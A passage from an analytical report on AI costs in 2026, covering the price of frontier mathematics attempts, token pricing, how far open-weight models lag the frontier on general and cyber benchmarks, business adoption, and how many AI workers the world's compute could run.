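| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The 14 successful attempts together cost about $4,600, around 2% of all spending. Another 172 attempts, on 56 other problems, produced nothing. A company that published only its successes could truthfully report an average cost of about $330 per successful attempt, even though its total spending was about $44,000 per problem solved.

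Spending eleven times as much solved two and a half times as many problems, but this is only a rough measure of diminishing returns, because some of the money went on solving the same problem again and the additional attempts did not follow a fixed plan. Costs also differed greatly between problems, which the $10,000 average does not show. Problem 74 was cheap to solve every time, while many others might have remained unsolved at ten times the budget.

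Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually spent $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Epoch AI charged the attempts at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, and the real rates turned out to be about twice as high. Epoch AI then counted only solutions that had cost no more than $300 at the real rates, which ruled out a $405 disproof of problem 1. Including that disproof, the model solved three problems with the larger budget. That run must have cost about $37,000 at real prices, or a little over $12,000 per solution.

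Writing proofs in Lean may also make the mathematics look more expensive than it is. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines. A model may find a correct argument but use up its budget before it can write the argument in a form Lean accepts.

Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that $10,000 may be a modest price for solving an important open problem. However, there is no good estimate of what the same work would cost if humans did it. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who asks what the same money would have achieved if paid to human mathematicians with strong incentives to find proofs. The post also discusses a mathematical result with a reported cost of $2,000, and argues that the calculation should include failed attempts and part of the cost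 of developing the model.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. This is strong evidence of what AI can do, but working out what each solution cost would also require knowing how many attempts were made and how much computing they all used.

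### Prices in November and December 2026

The two leading American developers cut the token prices of their best models by 20% in November 2026. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, cost $10 and $50 (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*).

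| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 | $5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The prices for Sol, Terra and Luna come from OpenAI's price list, as TecAdmin recorded it on 1 December. Luna's tokens cost one-eightieth as much as Astra's. Anthropic charges double its standard rate for a mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as fast, and OpenAI charges more for very long inputs.

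Whether OpenAI's best model has become more expensive since 2025 depends on which earlier model it is compared with. GPT-6.2 Astra's output tokens cost four times as much as GPT-5's, which sold for $10 per million, but less than those of GPT-5 pro, a version that used more computing and sold for $120. Some customers face higher prices as OpenAI retires old models. GPT-5 mini cost $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, costs $1 and $5.

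OpenAI also cut Astra's price for stored input by 60%, to $0.40 per million tokens, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*. An agent that spends most of its budget rereading earlier steps would save much more than 20%.

The cost of whole tasks appears to have fallen even further. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A 20% price cut could account for only a small part of that saving, so most of it would have to come from using fewer tokens and from cheaper stored input. If the claim is right, the cost of running OpenAI's best model fell sharply in about two and a half months, so frontier costs do not rise with every release.

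OpenAI also claims that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost per task. This comparison is less fair, because OpenAI tested Fable at its maximum effort setting and Astra at a lower one, and Fable's score covered only 113 of the 122 tasks. thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the developers' best scores were similar on most of OpenAI's charts, but OpenAI's models reached them at much lower cost. On Artificial Analysis's general index, Fable led at its maximum setting and tied with its rivals when set one step lower. Much of Fable's cost at the maximum setting therefore pays for a small advantage.

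Google's Gemini 4 Neon matched Fable 5.2 on coding tasks at about half the cost, according to Artificial Analysis data cited in HeadTopics' *「Gemini 4 Neon」が好調なGoogleがAIモデルへの支出額でAnthropicを抜きOpenRouterで首位に* (2026), a summary of a Japanese news article.

Average prices have fallen much faster than the list prices of the best models. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026) reports that the average price of a paid token on the marketplace OpenRouter fell by 83% between early January and mid-November 2026. The number of paid tokens rose 44-fold, so total spending still grew 7.6-fold. The average reflects both price cuts and a changing mix of models, including many far less capable than Astra or Fable.

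## How soon cheaper and open models catch up

A customer who moves work from the best model to a cheaper one usually loses some capability. Researchers often measure this gap as a lag, the number of months between a frontier model first reaching a score and an open-weight or cheaper model matching it. For the best open-weight models, most recent estimates fall between three and eight months.

### How researchers count the months

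The best open model can reach a given score only a few months after a closed model and still be well below the best model overall. In an example from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's general index, in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, but by the time GLM-5.2 came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 60.

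Epoch AI measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the frontier was not clearly ahead of that model. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so Epoch AI averaged it over the whole period and got four months. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The increase is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the newer figure covers only five months and one early or late release could move the average.

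The estimated lag depends on both the score and the definition of "clearly ahead". ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as caught up if the model beats the older frontier model in at least 5% of these recalculations, so an open model that is probably slightly worse can count as equal. If Epoch AI instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

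Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, shows how the stricter test works. Its ECI score of 151.6 was higher than that of GPT-5 (150.0), released eight months earlier, but lower than that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier. On the best estimates, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind the frontier when it came out.

The gap in points also suggests a lag of more than four months. Between January and May 2026, the best open model was on average 8 points behind (90% interval 7 to 11). That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

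### Lags on cyber tasks

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first comparison of open and closed models on hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack simulated company networks. The main network requires an attack of 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours.

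| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline estimate is a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The last row of the table falls outside that range. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older than DeepSeek V4-Pro and was not the best closed model for cyber work even at release, so DeepSeek's model was more than seven months behind on the long attack. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model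 stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The networks had no active defenders.

The open models were much cheaper at their developers' list prices. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, available five months later, cost 28 cents, a 45-fold difference. These comparisons exclude harder tasks that only one of the models could solve reliably, where the more expensive model may have been worth its price.

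AISI warns that its results apply only to cyber capabilities. Tests by its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), support this warning. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a lag of four months, but only matched GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

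AISI also cautions that the short lag may not last. GLM-5.2 matched models released no later than February 2026, but in April the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had measured. Later results suggest that open models have not quickly made similar gains. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on it, according to CAISI, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. But the leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, Epoch AI put the cyber lag of GLM-5.3, then the best open model on its cyber index, at six to seven months.

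### Why a lag can look too short

Developers choose which benchmark results to publish, which can make a lag look much shorter than it is. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, its published results showed the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

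Z.ai was similarly generous about GLM-5.2, placing its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much depends on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Published? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
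|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 98% | 96% | 95% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | Yes | 75% | 87% | 90% |
| ExploitBench (browser attacks) | Yes | 21% | 38% | 57% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | No | 42% | 61% | 80% |

The mathematics and science scores show little or no lag. All three models are close to the maximum on those tests, and their developers may also have optimised them for public benchmarks. The table can't show how much each factor narrows the gap. ExploitBench is public but still shows a large gap, which suggests that a test's difficulty matters as well as its secrecy. The tests with large gaps also require many steps, which magnifies small differences in reliability.

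*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared open models' lags on public and private benchmarks. The trends over time were similar, but the public benchmarks understated the lag by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's estimate of four months gives eight, which matches CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro but is longer than CAISI's six months for GLM-5.2. Epoch AI itself expects its figure to be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models, which leaves those models out of the comparison.

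Other errors make open models look weaker than they are. The LessWrong analysis notes that, to keep their questions secret, people with private benchmarks often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a poor host can lower a model's score. CAISI avoided this by running the models on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were also 5–10% lower when CAISI did not word its instructions as Z.ai recommends. AISI did not tune its setup for the open models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

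With these corrections, a lag of six to eight months is a more plausible general estimate for the best open models in 2026 than three or four months. The lag on a particular job may be shorter or much longer.

### Models that run on one graphics card

The largest open-weight models need a server with several expensive chips. Models small enough for a gaming computer are further behind, but by less than their size might suggest. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on a single high-end graphics card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500, according to a copy of the findings on Longterm Wiki. Epoch AI considered models with up to about 40 billion parameters. Stored at four bits each, 40 billion parameters take up 20 gigabytes, which fits in the card's 32 gigabytes of memory.

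The estimate is based on four measures: two exam-style benchmarks, Artificial Analysis's index, and LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The four measures also give little evidence of whether a small model can work unsupervised for hours. The estimate is more than a year old, and frontier models have since improved most visibly at such long tasks.

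For most people, the main attraction of running a model at home is control, because nobody else can withdraw the model, monitor its use or change its behaviour. Saving money is a weaker reason, because hosted models are already so cheap that a $2,500 graphics card would take a long time to pay for itself.

### Cheaper models from the frontier developers

Customers can save money without switching to an open model, because the leading developers also sell smaller, cheaper models. These catch up about as fast as open models do. GPT-5.6 Luna took about four months to match GPT-5.4, which the open model GLM-5.2 had matched only weeks earlier. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 156.3 on Epoch AI's index in May 2026, just below the 156.6 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model Google had released three months before.

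A small model from a leading developer can also cost about as much as a Chinese open one. When CAISI looked for an American model with similar ability and token prices to DeepSeek V4 Pro, only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, costing between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini. The 45-fold saving that AISI measured was much larger because the comparison was with Opus 4.5, Anthropic's expensive model.

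The developers' latest claims are stronger, though each company is describing its own products. OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 Sol comes close to GPT-6 Astra at about a fifth of the cost, and Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on most work. One-fifth is also the ratio of the two OpenAI models' token prices, so the saving on a whole task could be smaller if Sol needs more tokens than Astra.

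GPT-6 Astra's token prices were about twice those of the previous Sol model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in independent tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra cost $7.09 per coding task, only about 15% more than Sol, because it used a third as many tokens. Switching from Astra to Sol would therefore have saved much less than half the cost of these tasks.

Whether the cheaper model was as good depended on the test. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same score on Artificial Analysis's general index when Astra launched, according to figures quoted by Willison. On the company's coding index, Astra led by two points at first and by seven in the 9 September figures. Most of the seven-point lead came from Terminal-Bench, where Astra scored 56% and Sol 37%. Sol led on another benchmark, DeepSWE, by 72% to 68%.

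Sol had also come close to a rival's best model, Claude Fable 5. In July, The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* reported that Sol was one point behind on Artificial Analysis's index at a third of the cost. This independent evidence supports the idea that a cheaper model can come within a few points of the best one on average.

### When permission matters more than price

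Some capabilities are unavailable to most customers at any price. OpenAI has limited the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to selected users, and Anthropic has done the same with its Mythos models. Mythos 5.2 has the same token prices as Claude Fable 5.2, but a customer who can afford it may not be allowed to use it. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* puts the number of organisations approved to use the most cyber-capable American models at a few hundred.

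Because of the restrictions, a user without special access may get further with an open model that is months behind than with a better one that refuses the task. CAISI switched off the developers' safety filters when it measured the hacking skills of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but the filters stay on in the public versions. GLM-5.2, an open model, refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards.

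Anyone who downloads an open model can remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and the developer can't take the copies back. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The attacks worked on six Firefox releases and cost roughly $1,000 each. At that price, individual criminals could afford an ability that leading developers try to restrict to vetted users.

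AISI regards the lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have comparable tools. Only defenders with access benefit, however, and ORF Middle East objects that no list of approved organisations can anticipate who will be attacked next. It argues that most countries and companies may have to build their defences on open models for now. If so, many defenders will have no head start over attackers who use the same models.

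Limits on access can also make a capability look rarer than it is. Until an open model matches a restricted one, only the developer and approved users can benefit from the restricted model, even if it costs very little to run. After that, the restriction matters much less.

### Few firms use open models

Few businesses use open models, even though they can. In August 2026, only 3.6% of the American businesses tracked by Ramp, a company that provides payment cards and expense software, used open or Chinese models. In the same month, 43.8% paid Anthropic and 39.8% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Among businesses that spent anything on AI, the share using open or Chinese models was 6.4%, up from 4.5% in January.

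Ramp can't see which models its customers run. It counts payments to platforms that offer many models, including closed ones, so it thinks the true share is probably lower. But its method misses firms that download a model and run it on their own machines. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* describes some users doing this. Ramp also counts businesses, not tokens, so a few heavy users could account for a lot of work. Its customers may also not be typical of American business.

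The firms that use these platforms are mostly enthusiastic about AI in general. In June their median spending on AI was $248 per employee, about 23 times that of the median business that pays for AI, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Of these firms, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. They seem to use open models for some tasks and keep closed ones for the rest. A marketing manager at MiniMax, a Chinese developer, told WNYC that customers want cheaper tokens for repetitive tasks that don't need the best model.

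Cheap closed models appear to be spreading faster than open ones. Ramp reports that growth in token use came mainly from mid-priced models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series. The most expensive families' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% by the time of Ramp's September letter. Some companies had made a cheaper model the default for their staff. A firm can do this without finding a new supplier, reviewing a new contract or deciding whether to trust a Chinese developer, which may explain why it is more common than moving to an open model.

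Open models may still affect firms that never use them, by giving closed developers a reason to charge less. In its letter on the June data, Ramp saw the lack of broad price cuts as a sign that OpenAI and Anthropic were not losing much business to open models. Both companies cut prices over the summer, and the average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68. Ramp's data can't show how much of that drop was a response to open models, because OpenAI and Anthropic were also competing with each other and customers were moving to cheaper models.

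## How many AI workers the world's chips could run

Even a model that costs far less than a worker can't replace many workers if there are too few chips to run it. The basic calculation is a single division:

number of AI workers = available compute ÷ compute one worker needs

Researchers usually count available compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The blogger caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that an hour of expert labour takes about 0.5 H100-hours, so one H100 does the work of two experts. If every chip ran AI workers, the world's chips could run about 40 million.

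If a new capability needed 100 times as much compute, an hour of work would take 50 H100-hours. The same chips could then run only 400,000 workers.

Both counts cover only tasks the systems can do. The half-hour figure comes from software tasks that models already solved, so it doesn't follow that AI could fill 40 million jobs. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a test of six models on tasks from its own work. None of the models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

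The counts also assume that every chip is installed and running AI workers. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, because installation takes months. Developers also need many of those chips for training. If 16 million were operating and 44% of them ran models, roughly OpenAI's share in 2025, the count would fall from 40 million AI workers to 14 million.

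Chips can run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. So 40 million AI workers running nonstop would work as many hours as 168 million full-time employees. This comparison overstates their usefulness if the work has to happen during office hours.

### Where the half-hour comes from

caseymilkweed worked backwards from prices. In METR's tests, $80 of model use at list prices did roughly the same work as 13 hours of human labour, or about $6 per hour. Renting an H100 from Amazon's cloud service cost about twice that, so $6 paid for half an hour.

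The count therefore depends on the rental price. Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?* reports that Amazon charged $5.97 per H100-hour in October 2026 under one of its plans. At that price, $6 buys about one H100-hour, which would halve the count to 20 million workers, even though the chips could do just as much work as before. A model's list price also includes the seller's markup. If only a third of the $6 went toward chips, an hour of labour would take about a third of an H100-hour at Amazon's October price, and the count would rise to 60 million.

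The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, an eight-hour run cost about $123, or $15 per hour. By caseymilkweed's method, that is about 1.25 H100-hours per hour of labour, and at that rate the world's chips could run 16 million workers. Better reuse of stored text would have made those runs cheaper, since the agents read about 29 million tokens and wrote only half a million. But if half of all attempts failed, each finished hour of work would need twice the compute.

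caseymilkweed's own count used the 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had supplied by the end of 2024, which gives 8 million workers, or about 1% of the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers. The post projects that chips could support 10% of them in 2026 and all of them in 2027 if inference costs keep falling tenfold a year. But falls that large are for a fixed level of capability, and a system able to take over many more jobs would probably need more compute per hour. Part of the fall in prices may also come from lower profit margins, which don't free any chips.

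### Seven million workers at OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks its models could do. It compared the number of tokens OpenAI's models processed in a day with the number a person would need for a day's work.

Epoch AI estimated in two ways how many tokens OpenAI processed a day. The first estimate started from computing capacity. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, which could do around 10²⁵ operations a day at realistic efficiency. GPT-5 probably needed between 100 and 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could process roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimate started from usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, and at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for software developers' use, that makes 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's median estimate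 was 19 trillion.

It is much harder to estimate how many tokens match a person's daily work. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI could run 80 million AI workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for software tasks that took people an hour, which is 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a full day. At that rate, OpenAI could run only 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two approaches to get its median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

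Epoch AI's median is fairly close to caseymilkweed's figure. OpenAI's inference chips supplied 11.5 million H100-hours a day, and 7 million people working eight hours supply 56 million hours of labour, so each hour of labour took about 0.2 H100-hours. The ends of Epoch AI's interval correspond to 3.6 and 0.005 H100-hours. An estimate of 0.5 H100-hours is therefore plausible, but the true figure could be many times higher or lower.

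Comparisons with the human brain give a much lower count. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations per second, OpenAI's chips could match only about 100,000 brains. This method assumes that a model needs as much computing as a brain to do the same work. The token method is the better guide to work that models can already do, because it uses what models needed on a set of tasks.

Seven million digital workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but only about 0.2% of a world workforce of roughly 3.5 billion. They could make a much larger difference in a small field such as AI development. The leading AI developers together employ around 10,000 people, by Epoch AI's rough count, so even the low end of its interval would give them 40 digital workers per employee.

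### Hundreds of millions of agents

A year later, Li and Bye (2026) published a much larger estimate, also for Epoch AI, in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory whose supply limits chip production. So Li and Bye used forecast shipments of this memory for 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many chips manufacturers could make, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's GB300. They then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run at once.

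The world's chips could run an estimated tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the most capable models. Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. DeepSeek V4 Pro is cheaper to run, so the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents based on it, which would work as many hours as 8 billion employees. But these agents would be less capable, since the model was about eight months behind the frontier in US government tests.

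| Estimate | Hardware | What counts as a worker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| caseymilkweed | Nvidia chips supplied by the end of 2024 | The output of an expert on solved software tasks | 8 million |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's inference chips | The tokens needed for an eight-hour day's work | 7 million (0.4 to 300 million) |
| Li and Bye, best models | Chips that manufacturers could make in 2025–2027 | 40 hours a week of a running agent | 140 to 700 million |
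| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same chips | 40 hours a week of a running agent | 8 billion |

Most of the difference between Epoch AI's two estimates comes from the amount of hardware. The earlier one covers 480,000 H100-equivalents at one company. The same method gives about 290 million workers when applied to all 20 million sold by the end of 2025. That is within Li and Bye's range for the best models. Li and Bye also assume that all the chips run agents, although developers would need some for training and data centres may not be ready in time.

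The estimates also count different things. Epoch AI tried to measure how much human work the tokens could do, while Li and Bye count the hours an agent runs. An agent might do a day's work in one of those hours, or spend it on a mistake. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) argues that many agents don't resemble employees, because they spend most of their time waiting for a person's next instruction. A digital employee would have to take a rough request, plan the work and finish it alone.

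Li and Bye's memory-based estimate suits agents better than one based on tokens. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that by August 2026, agents on the marketplace OpenRouter were using about five times as many tokens as people, but more than 85% of the agents' tokens were stored text. Stored text takes up memory but isn't new work, so counting all tokens could greatly overstate the number of workers.

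### Running copies on the training chips

Some writers expect the first human-level AI to arrive with a huge workforce, because its developer could use the chips that trained it to run copies. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (2022). He took from earlier research an estimate that training a human-level system would require 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would require 10¹⁴ per second. The computing used for training could then run copies for

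10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 317 million years, which is enough for 317 million copies to work for one year.

The result depends on a training run of 10³⁰ operations, which would cost $10 trillion at the 10¹⁷ operations per dollar that Gundlach and colleagues assume. If developers reached human level with 10²⁷ operations, and each copy needed as much computing as Karnofsky assumed, the same calculation would give only 317,000 copies running for a year.

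Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a similar claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the resources used to train a powerful model, which may arrive within a few years, will be enough to run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He also describes a country of 50 million geniuses, but as a thought experiment, not a calculation from the number of chips. At 0.5 H100-hours per hour of work, 50 million workers would need 25 million H100-equivalents, more than the world had bought by the end of 2025.

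A developer could run millions of AI workers on the chips it used to train the model. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model, because the chips also have to work out how to adjust its parameters. Suppose a developer spends 90 days training a model on 20 trillion tokens. In the next 90 days, the same chips could process 60 trillion tokens, or 667 billion a day. That is enough for 2.8 million workers if each uses 240,000 tokens per working day, but only 83,000 to 830,000 if each uses the 0.8 to 8 million tokens GPT-5 needed for a day's work on software.

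The real numbers could be lower, because chips generating output spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. They could also be higher, because developers now also use a lot of compute to train models by trial and error, and the example doesn't count those chips. Running copies faster doesn't increase the total work they can do, because a copy that works ten times as fast uses at least ten times as much compute per hour. A developer with enough chips to run ten million copies at human speed could run at most a million at ten times that speed.

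The argument is weaker for models that reason at length, as Ord's work on inference scaling implies. If a new capability takes 100 times as many tokens per hour of work, the chips in the example could run 28,000 workers instead of 2.8 million.

A developer would also need chips for experiments, and would probably want to start training its next model. In 2025 OpenAI used only about 44% of its compute for inference. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* calls it "irregular" to assume that millions of AI researchers would run on the cluster that trained them, because cloud companies buy most of their compute to serve customers. It adds that profits from those customers have to pay for training and experiments. This is a good objection to the idea that a developer could put all the copies to work on its own research. It matters less for the automation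 of jobs, because most AI workers would reach employers through the compute used to serve customers.

### How much compute the leading developers control

The five developers with the most compute together probably had less than half of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The table uses the two estimates of compute per worker to show how many AI workers each developer could run if it used all its chips for inference.

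| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Workers at 0.5 H100-hours | Workers at 50 H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 3.4 million | 34,000 |
| Anthropic | At least 1 million | At least 2 million | At least 20,000 |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | 1.2 to 1.4 million | 12,000 to 14,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Just under 2 million | Just under 4 million | Just under 40,000 |
| Meta's AI laboratory | About 1 million | About 2 million | About 20,000 |

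The last two rows are the least certain. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but about half of that went to its cloud business, and the rest also had to run services such as recommendations. Meta used perhaps half of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements its users see. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic exclude the chips on which cloud companies run their models for customers. Including those chips might add about 25% to each figure.

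The leaders' share of the world's compute is likely to grow. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total tripled each year. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% between them and both grew at OpenAI's rate, with the world's total still tripling, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. They can also rent chips from competitors. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one.

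Once the leaders used most of the world's chips, their growth would depend on how fast manufacturers could make more. Epoch AI expects total spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Keeping up fourfold growth from there would mean more than doubling that spending every year. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

### When chips would limit automation

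Automation could stall because AI workers cost more than people or because there are too few chips to run them. Which limit applies depends largely on how many H100-hours it takes to do an hour of human work. The table assumes that the systems can do any knowledge work and that all 20 million H100-equivalents run nonstop at Amazon's October price of $5.97 per hour. It compares them with a person who costs $100 an hour.

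| H100-hours per hour of labour | Chip cost per hour of labour | Full-time workers the chips could match | Share of one billion knowledge workers | What limits automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $0.30 | 1.7 billion | Over 100% | Neither |
| 0.5 | $3 | 168 million | 17% | Chips |
| 5 | $30 | 17 million | 1.7% | Chips |
| 50 | $299 | 1.7 million | 0.17% | Price |

An AI worker costs less than a person if it uses less than about 17 H100-hours per hour of labour. But the world's chips could run enough AI workers to match all one billion knowledge workers only if each used less than about 0.08 H100-hours per hour of labour. Between those two figures, which are 200-fold apart, employers would want more AI workers than the chips could run. The 168 million AI workers in the second row would equal about 5% of the world's workers, though many of those people do physical work that would also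 require robots.

If AI could do only a small part of knowledge work, existing chips might be enough. Doing 5% of it at 0.5 H100-hours would take about 6 million H100-equivalents, at most half of those in operation at the end of 2025. Chip supply becomes a serious limit only when AI can do a large share of many jobs.

In a shortage, employers would bid up the price of chips. If an hour of AI labour took 0.5 H100-hours, a firm could pay almost $200 per H100-hour before a human worker at $100 an hour became cheaper. The price of AI labour could then stay close to human wages even if it cost very little to produce, and the chips would go to whoever could pay most.

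Rental prices have risen but are still far below that level. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of chip time had risen about 30% in 2026. Amazon's October price of $5.97 was 15% higher than in August, according to Westenberg, even though older chips usually get cheaper. If firms could already replace staff by renting chips, they would have good reason to bid prices much higher. The modest increase suggests that current systems can't do enough of most jobs without help, or that firms are slow to use them.

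Manufacturers may also build more capacity than customers want. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the planned compute served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if leading developers' annual revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If demand didn't grow faster than that, sellers would have to cut prices or leave chips idle.

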